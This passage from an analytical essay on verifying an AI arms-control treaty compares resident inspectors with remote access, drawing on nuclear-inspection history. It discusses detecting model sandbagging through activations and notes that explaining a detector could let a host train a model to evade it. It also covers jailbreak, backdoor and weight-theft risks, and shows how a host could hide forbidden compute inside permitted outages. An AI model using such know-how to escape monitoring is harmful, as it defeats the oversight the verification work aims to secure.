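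A second team can easily repeat a test run through an interface, using the same questions and settings, to see whether it gets the same score, but nobody can repeat a resident's impression that a meeting went quiet when she walked in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable results are also useful between rival states because a third country could check them.

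The last advantage concerns capture, which happens when inspectors become too close to the people they inspect. Gyges argues that METR was not independent of Anthropic even before it moved in. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the laboratories. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has inside the company. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

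Working remotely would weaken an evaluator's social ties to the company's staff, but the evaluator would still depend on the company's goodwill. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this affected how readily it objected to redactions. A remote evaluator who needs the company's cooperation for the next test has the same reason to be polite. A treaty could remove that reason by making access a right. It could also provide for rotating inspectors, which costs less when they work remotely.

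Friendship seems a smaller danger if the inspectors come from a rival state. They might instead face pressure from the host's security services, which would be harder to resist while living in the host's country.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three ways embedding could fail: evaluators might lack the access they need, they might have too few resources, or their findings might have little influence on decisions. A remote arrangement could fail just as easily in any of these ways.

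### Thirty inspectors at Votkinsk

Arms control has used both resident inspectors and remote monitoring for decades. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes the best-known case of rivals hosting each other's resident inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that no truck left with a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors monitored a factory in Utah in the same way. The arrangement lasted thirteen years, continuing after the Soviet Union collapsed.

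Votkinsk is good evidence that hostile governments can tolerate each other's resident inspectors for a long time. Thirty people working forty hours a week could keep about seven on duty at all hours, so the inspectors could provide something like continuous coverage. But they only had to watch a gate for an object the size of a truck, whereas whole-lab inspectors would have to read the engineers' messages and judge the purpose of experiments.

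Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. These inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

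This does not show that remote monitoring works better. An international institution has far more sites to watch than two rivals do, so it has a stronger reason to automate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or little more than two per facility. For the rest of the year it relies on cameras that run continuously, seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or door, and equipment that transmits data from the site. Inspectors visit occasionally to keep this equipment trustworthy.

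Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how often nuclear verification failed. He sorted the treaties into three groups: those that stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that ban tests. The strongest system in each group had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. His count would miss any undetected violation, so the true record may be slightly worse.

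The three successful systems used different mixes of people and instruments. The test bans rely mainly on about 300 sensor stations that pick up vibrations and airborne particles from far away. The arms limits combined satellites with visits on the ground, and the IAEA measured nuclear material on site and kept it under surveillance. Using a method suited to what had to be detected seems to have mattered more than the number of inspectors.

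The IAEA's older, weaker agreements concentrated on declared facilities, and its inspectors repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments greatly strengthened the rules afterward. A resident observer at a declared AI laboratory would also be unable to see work at undeclared sites.

### When Iran took down the cameras

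Iran's dealings with the IAEA show what happens when a state withdraws from continuous monitoring. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the agency's cameras recorded the workshops where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings in 2021 and removed the cameras in June 2022. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there, but the agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges and parts Iran was making.

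New cameras could not have fixed this, because they would have shown only what the workshops made from then on. Parts made during the unwatched months could have been anywhere, so the agency would first have needed a new count, based on production records, interviews and visits.

After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the inspectors left the country, so visits ended too. The agency could then no longer verify the enriched uranium it had measured until that month. Visits and remote monitoring both depended on the host's consent, as remote access to AI models does.

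For the biological project, the equivalent loss would be a week without meter readings. Afterwards the evaluator could check that all 1,000 chips were still there, but not what they had calculated that week. The chips' log might be an accurate record of the work, or the host might have written the entries later. After an unexplained gap in nuclear monitoring, inspectors at least have material they can find and weigh.

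Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in their data that forbid a state to interfere with the other side's own means of surveillance, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment. All of them come from treaties between two parties. An AI agreement could include similar clauses for meters and cameras, so that switching off a device would itself be a violation, whatever the chips were doing.

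### Where the comparison fails

Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. A camera can follow a container of uranium across a hall, but at the biological project it would show people typing and racks of identical chips. Weights and test questions leave as copies through a network cable while the originals stay in place, so an inventory can balance perfectly even after copies have left.

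Some of the older treaties also covered material whose purpose was easier to judge. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent that they say has no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors at a chemical plant can often check whether a substance is present, but inspectors of exempt research have to judge whether permitted activity is serving a forbidden end. They could get that wrong as easily in the building as they could remotely.

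Resident observers are also harder to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The companies under inspection would want to hire good AI inspectors themselves. Remote teams have this problem too, but they can at least borrow an expert for a few days.

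Inspection rules for AI would also go out of date quickly, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997, by comparison, still largely work. Inspectors who have spent a year inside a laboratory might be the first to notice that a procedure no longer fits how the staff work. I think this is one of the better arguments for resident observers.

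### Routine checks from afar, visits for the rest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a mixed system for AI. It would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing, along with whatever data companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when the data showed an anomaly or a government asked. This monitoring is much coarser than remote access to models and logs. It might reveal an undeclared data centre, but it could not show whether a declared project matched its declaration, so a check on exempt research would need both monitoring and remote access.

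For the biological project, inspectors might spend a few days at the laboratory before work began. They would count the 1,000 chips, trace the cables, fit the meters, seal the cabinets and put cameras at the exits of the machine hall. The cameras would do automatically what the inspectors at Votkinsk did at the factory gate. They could record someone wheeling out a server but could not detect data leaving.

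The checks would then be remote for the month and would consist of tests of the three versions, nightly hashes, comparisons of the log with the meters, and re-runs of randomly chosen work. The inspectors would return if a seal broke, a hash failed to arrive or the meter readings did not match the log. At the end they would collect the equipment and interview the staff.

A few unannounced visits in between would catch things that the instruments miss. Suppose inspectors arrive on two random days out of thirty. An undeclared server that stood in a storeroom all month would be there on both days. If it was there for only ten days, they would have a 56 per cent chance of visiting while it was there. For something that happened on only two days, the chance falls to 13 per cent. Visits are therefore good at finding equipment that stays in place, while meters are better at finding brief diversions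 on declared chips. Both would probably miss a brief diversion on undeclared chips.

The agreement would have to specify what triggers the inspectors' return. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to demand such inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. They propose that anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

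Automatic triggers need careful thresholds. If an honest project has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each night, it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one in thirty nights. An agency watching fifty such projects would make about 15 needless visits a month. Raising the threshold would reduce these visits but let larger discrepancies through. The agency could first ask for an explanation and a re-run, and send people only if these didn't resolve the matter. That would give the host some time to remove evidence, so the cameras at the exits would have to keep running meanwhile.

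The proposals disagree about whether inspectors or technical tools should come first. AI Frontiers proposes starting with inspectors, who need no new technology, and developing better technical tools in the meantime. Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections for medium-range missiles before long-range ones. If AI agreements followed that pattern, governments might agree to a remote connection years before they agreed to admit residents, even though the remote tools are less mature.

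If a host admits residents early, they could help test the instruments that might later take over some of their work. For a few months, the residents and the meters would monitor the same chips. The residents could ask the laboratory to run small unlogged jobs at times unknown to the remote team, then check how many the remote team found.

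## Does remote access cost the host less in secrets and sovereignty?

Remote access usually requires the host to give up less secrecy and sovereignty, because the host can decide beforehand which information will leave the laboratory, while a resident observer sees and remembers things that nobody planned to show. The difference shrinks as remote evaluators get more access. The host's advantage also comes partly from being able to narrow or cut off the connection, which gives the evaluator weaker evidence.

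### Why evidence of compliance gives away secrets

Arms control agreements could save governments enormous sums, yet they are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to what they call the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain the rarity of agreements, because a state could always admit enough inspectors to remove the doubt.

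In their model, one state may arm secretly while another monitors it. Each attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. The cheating state loses the benefits of the agreement if the other side detects the attempt or if the new weapons appear, so its chance of losing them is λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving aside the model's discount on future payoffs, the state will keep its promise if:

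[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the most the agreement can offer the state, G is what the state would gain from arming successfully rather than being punished, and k is the cost of an attempt. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, the agreement is worth 10, and success is worth 35. The probability of detection must then be at least 50 per cent. If success were worth 45, that probability would have to be at least 75 per cent. A host that expected one forbidden experiment to give it a decisive lead would therefore need very close monitoring.

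There is also an upper limit on how much monitoring a state will accept, because close enough monitoring would reveal weaknesses that the other side would gain more by exploiting than by keeping the agreement. If the host in the example could safely accept only enough monitoring for a 40 per cent chance of detection, no agreement would be possible. Remote access could raise this limit if it reveals less about everything else for the same chance of catching a violation.

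Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit. This could apply to the biological project if the laboratory's chips also serve commercial products or intelligence agencies. The secret may be a weakness. In the early 1930s Britain resisted arms inspections partly because they would have shown how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A laboratory that had fallen behind its rivals might likewise keep evaluators away to hide the fact, even if its research were legitimate.

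The negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty limited inspections to protect each side's secrets. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. It later devised a sensor for the Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Both sides knew the narrower inspections would miss some violations but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

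### Secrets in harmless-looking records

In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that a tool that detects more violations may also expose more secrets, which could make states less willing to sign an agreement. She thinks a great deal depends on "demonstrable control", meaning that the monitored state can limit what a tool collects, for instance by fixing its resolution or switching it off at certain times, and can check that the limits hold.

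Remote access lets the host control the model versions, the number of queries and how often the power meters report. It is harder for an evaluator to show that its own tool collects only what it should, because the evaluator may have to explain how the tool works. If the tool looks for signs of sandbagging in a model's activations, that explanation could help a dishonest host train the model to avoid detection.

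*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this theory to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, is particularly concerned about collateral inference, learning a host's secrets from data it shared only to show compliance. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Either reveals more when an intelligence agency combines it with satellite images, job advertisements and published research.

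The biological project's records would permit an inference of this kind. Suppose the research plan says that one fine-tuning run will take 5 × 10²² operations, and the meters show that the 1,000 chips worked on it for 35 hours. A little arithmetic gives the speed of each chip:

5 × 10²² operations ÷ (1,000 chips × 126,000 seconds) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

That is about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum. If developers in the evaluator's own country reach only 30 per cent, the evaluator learns that the host has a better method that gets about a third more work from the same chips, but not what the method is.

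Daley would require what he calls filterability, meaning that the parties can separate the evidence of compliance from the secret, and the host can verify what the evaluator collected, kept and disclosed. The missile sensor came close to meeting this requirement. For the biological project, a program in an enclave could compare the meters with the plan and report each night only whether they matched. The evaluator would receive thirty answers instead of the 43.2 million readings the chips would produce at one per minute each.

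Daley cites research that measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that filtering can work against a state. He also warns that an adversary can store the data and analyse it later with better AI. A host would have to estimate what thirty nights of readings might reveal to systems that do not exist yet, which seems a strong reason to release as few readings as possible.

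### What can leak through a connection

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the ways outside testing could harm a developer. RUSI published it in May, after three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies.

They identify seven risks and treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of them. Model theft covers copying the weights and distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model. Manipulation means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor. Jailbreaking means getting past the model's safeguards without altering it. The other three risks are accidental exposure, stolen passwords or keys, and access that continues after its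 agreed end.

Hurel and colleagues' matrix rates each risk for each kind of access. The paper's summary mentions six kinds, but the matrix has eight rows. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and a low rating means it contributes little. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Continued access |
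|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading its internal values and weights | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing them | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and system instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
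| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals carries the most risk overall, and that questioning the model and seeing evaluation results carry the least. But an evaluator of exempt research needs some of the riskier access. To look for sandbagging, it would examine the model's internal values, which is rated in the matrix as a high risk for theft. It would also check the training data to compare the project with its plan, and that is rated as a high risk for reconstruction.

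An evaluator who can only send questions to a model can still extract some of what it can do. In 2025 OpenAI claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models by misusing an ordinary customer interface to send automated queries on a large scale. An evaluator's few thousand questions about biology would be much less useful for distillation, and the host could limit their number.

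Handing evaluators the weights is far more dangerous than giving them remote access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta could not recall the copies. Remote access avoids this problem as long as the weights stay with the host.

The ratings are a rough guide, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge. Developers disclose little about security failures, so the ratings rest on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. The matrix also doesn't specifically address compute accounts. Its infrastructure row covers the design of the servers, network and cooling, but a treaty evaluator would mainly want to know which jobs ran and when.

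Google, which supported the project, is one of the companies that would have to grant such access, so it has an interest in how serious the risks appear. A bigger limitation for a treaty is that Hurel and colleagues considered only private evaluators and independent researchers, and left out government regulators. Their framework covers the risk that a foreign state steals a trusted evaluator's password, but under an agreement between rivals the foreign state would be the evaluator and would already have the password.

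This changes which of their proposed controls are useful. They recommend enclaves, systems that block file exports, narrow interfaces for each test, and passwords that expire. All of these would restrain a rival government as well as a private company. They also recommend vetting the evaluator's staff and signing contracts that protect intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy data. But a host could hardly vet another government's intelligence officers, and no court could make that government delete its files, so the host would have to rely almost entirely on the technical controls.

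### What can leak through a person

A resident observer can learn secrets through conversation, without access to the host's computer systems. An engineer might explain at lunch why an expensive training run failed, which could save a competitor from repeating it. No system would record the disclosure, and the host could not limit or delete it afterwards. Many of the innovations in Barnett's study took years of work to find, but a specialist could probably explain the main idea of one in an hour.

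Resident observers also meet the laboratory's staff, and Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources. After a few months, an observer would know which researchers were short of money or angry with their managers. A remote evaluator would meet researchers only in interviews that the host knew about.

Governments have long expected inspectors to spy. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and each government quietly accepted it. Their agreements survived, perhaps because both sides were spying on similar terms. With AI, the country with the more advanced laboratories would have less reason to accept such an arrangement.

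Inspection went much worse in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and it helped the IAEA check the nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, so information about his movements and guards was extremely valuable.

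The inspectors had good reasons to visit the places Saddam Hussein most wanted to protect. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Iraq kept obstructing visits to these sites, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding something, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

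An observer in a laboratory is unlikely to threaten the host government's survival, so the stakes would be lower, but the same misunderstanding could easily occur. A host might close a room to an observer because it contained a military project, and the observer's government might suspect that it contained undeclared chips. This dispute would arise less often with remote access because the evaluator would have no right to enter any room, but the evaluator would also have no chance of finding undeclared chips there.

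A visitor could also plant a device, such as a recorder under a desk or a small transmitter attached to a server. The host could search observers and sweep the rooms for devices after they leave, but this would be expensive and unpleasant. Remote monitoring reduces this risk but does not remove it. Somebody has to install the meters and cameras, and the host may suspect that the evaluator has hidden a microphone or radio inside them. The host would want to open and examine the equipment first, while the evaluator would want to make sure that the host changed nothing.

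Another advantage of a remote connection at sensitive sites is that it need not reveal where the chips are, whereas a resident observer has to know the location. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist telling an adversary where to find computers that have become important to their military power. They describe special hardware that could monitor chips closely while making them very hard to locate.

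### The evaluator has secrets too

The evaluator also risks revealing secrets, because its test questions may expose what its government knows about weapons. Working on site makes little difference to this risk, since a resident who types the questions into the host's computer exposes them just as much as a remote evaluator who sends them over a connection. Either could use an enclave to protect them.

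Remote evaluators can reveal more through their requests than residents do. Suppose a spy tells the evaluator's government that the laboratory ran something forbidden on the night of the 14th. A remote evaluator who asks for that night's records may alert the host to the spy. The evaluator could disguise its interest by asking for several other nights as well, but it would then have to read more records and take up more of the host's time. A resident who is free to browse could look at the right night among many others without asking anyone.

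*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that governments hesitate to say they have detected a violation if doing so would reveal secret intelligence methods. An evaluator may therefore know that a project is dishonest but be unable to prove it to other parties. Ordinary access to the project would help by giving the evaluator evidence it can use openly.

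### Do laboratories already leak everything?

AI Frontiers, which advocates full inspection, replies that host states would lose little because rivals can steal their laboratories' secrets anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and post discoveries on the company's internal chat. A foreign government could bribe or threaten some of them, break into the laboratory's network, or tamper with hardware before delivery. AI Frontiers argues that if a country tried to race ahead in secret, its rival would soon steal its methods and catch up.

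The commentary names no actual theft, but Hurel and colleagues give an example of the insider threat. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage, alleging that he stole information about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputing centres. Public details of the case did not show whether anyone had used the information to reproduce a model. The case supports the claim that laboratories leak, but does not show that they have no secrets left to protect.

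Under a stricter test from Harack and colleagues, a host would lose no secrets to inspection if foreign intelligence agencies could already be expected to have discovered everything it might accidentally reveal. That condition is very hard to meet. A stolen file may be old, incomplete or deliberately false, and the thief may not know which. An inspector with current access to the laboratory's systems could resolve those doubts, so inspection would make even stolen information more valuable.

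Another problem with the reply is that a government that could already see everything in a rival's laboratory could check the exempt research without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found that states make agreements without inspections when their own intelligence is good enough. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, for example, limited large warships, which spies and journalists could easily see under construction.

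A weaker form of the argument can survive. A successful training method may be known to a thousand people in a laboratory, and the next employee who resigns may take it to a rival, while only five people know about a forbidden experiment. The rival would then already have much of what the host wanted to protect, but not the evidence the evaluator needed. Inspecting widely known methods would therefore reveal less that is new to a rival. This applies much less to weights, military projects or results that only a few people have seen.

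The burden would also fall unevenly. Daley notes that a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little incentive to accept monitoring, while a country that is behind may welcome it. A leader could reasonably respond to the AI Frontiers argument by improving its security before admitting anyone. Remote access would suit the leader better than resident observers, because it would not have to exempt a group of foreigners from the new security measures.

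### Whose soil, whose law?

Hosting a resident observer limits a state's sovereignty, starting with the observer's legal status. Inspectors need protection from arrest and searches to report honestly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the personal inviolability of diplomats and protects their papers, and the host of a resident AI observer would probably have to grant something similar. The host could expel an observer who photographed a whiteboard, but might be unable to prosecute them. A government could find this immunity hard to defend at home, especially if the laboratory belonged to a private company that had never agreed to it.

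Remote evaluators stay in their own country, so the host doesn't have to make the awkward concession of granting them immunity. But the host gains no better legal remedy if they misuse what they see, because its police can't arrest them abroad, just as they couldn't arrest resident observers with immunity.

Which law governs the data depends largely on where they are stored. Records that the evaluator reads in a viewer stay on the host's servers and under the host's law. Once the evaluator has a copy at home, courts, the legislature or intelligence agencies in its own country might demand it. An agreement could forbid such demands, as the 1946 convention on the United Nations' privileges protects the UN's archives, but the host would have to trust a rival government to comply.

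Moving the tests to a third country brings in another legal system, and perhaps two. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require an American cloud company to produce data stored abroad. A neutral data centre in Switzerland would therefore not reassure China or a Chinese laboratory if an American company ran it. An enclave would help because, unless someone had compromised it, the company could hand over only encrypted files.

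Location may also make no legal difference, since an order like the American one of June 2026 would presumably shut out residents too. But a resident can usually avoid the less visible loss of access caused by someone changing a setting.

### Who holds the off switch?

The laboratory and its government can both end remote access without sending anyone home, and the company that runs the servers may be able to do so too. The host can also reduce access gradually by limiting queries, delaying approvals or withholding one version of a model. This control is probably the arrangement's most attractive feature for a government worried about sovereignty, because a government that feels threatened can cut off access without a public confrontation, as Washington briefly did with Britain in 2026.

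Coe and Vaynman's model gives some reason to think that an evaluator could accept this. When a state shuts out monitors, the other side can see it and respond at once, whereas secret cheating may go undetected for some time. The model also implies that a host has less reason to shut out a monitor that learns little it could exploit, so remote access should be more stable than residence.

An interrupted connection is often harder to interpret than the expulsion of inspectors, because the cause might be a failed cable, a security update, a dangerous model or deliberate deception. If the agreement required the connection to work 99 per cent of the time, the host could cut it for 7.2 of the biological project's 720 hours without breaking the rule. Using all 1,000 chips, the host could run about ten forbidden experiments of 10²¹ operations each in that time.

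Sealed meters that keep recording during an interruption would close much of this gap. The host could still disconnect, but it would have to hand over the missing readings afterwards or explain why it couldn't. If the agreement also made the chips stop whenever access lapsed, a grace period of, say, ten minutes would allow for genuine faults.

The evaluator's government could make a stronger threat. AI Frontiers suggests that a country could respond to refused or revoked access by slowing the other country's AI development through export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Such threats might deter a host from withdrawing access completely, but they would not be credible as a response to an outage lasting one afternoon. A host could exploit this by causing only interruptions too minor to justify a crisis. Sabotage would also violate the host's sovereignty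 far more seriously than any inspector would.

### The cost of a narrow connection

If the host lets only ten megabytes a day leave its system, enough for more than a million words of answers, stealing the 1,000-gigabyte weights of a trillion-parameter model through the connection would take about 274 years. Someone in the building with access to the right machine could copy them onto a pocket-sized drive. However, a limit that protects the host's secrets may also make a test impossible.

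However, the evaluator wants to look for sandbagging, which requires the model's activations. A large model might have 80 layers, each producing 8,000 values for every token. At two bytes per value, the activations for a single 1,000-token prompt would fill 1.28 gigabytes. Sending them through the same connection would take 128 days, four times the length of the biological project. The evaluator could instead submit a program to run on the host's side, as in the flexible query interface, but would again have to trust the host to run it faithfully.

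Daley describes how such limits can start a cycle. The host restricts its data because it fears espionage. The restriction leaves the evaluator less certain that the host is complying, so the evaluator asks for more access, and the host becomes more suspicious. Better analysis does not necessarily end the cycle, because it extracts more evidence of compliance and more secrets from the same records. In the biological project, thirty nightly yes-or-no answers would protect the host very well as long as every answer was yes. If one was no, the evaluator would not know what had gone wrong and would have to ask for the readings the host wanted to protect.

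Filtering can slow this cycle by limiting each new release to the information the request requires. How much uncertainty to tolerate is still a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither government based its figure on seismology. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

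Opponents of an AI agreement could use the weaknesses of remote access in the same way. They could describe a single experiment that the meters might miss and argue that the whole arrangement was therefore worthless. Supporters could answer that the experiment would be hard to hide and the penalty severe, but they could not guarantee detection. To limit such disputes, Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on the kinds of cheating to test for and have independent teams repeat the tests.

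Rivals may therefore not begin with the least intrusive option. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make a country's adversaries more willing to sign arms control agreements. States that previously relied on informal understandings then choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take the risk of intensive verification. The United States and China look more like the second group on AI. If they reached an agreement, both might find remote access insufficient, because either could quietly restrict it.
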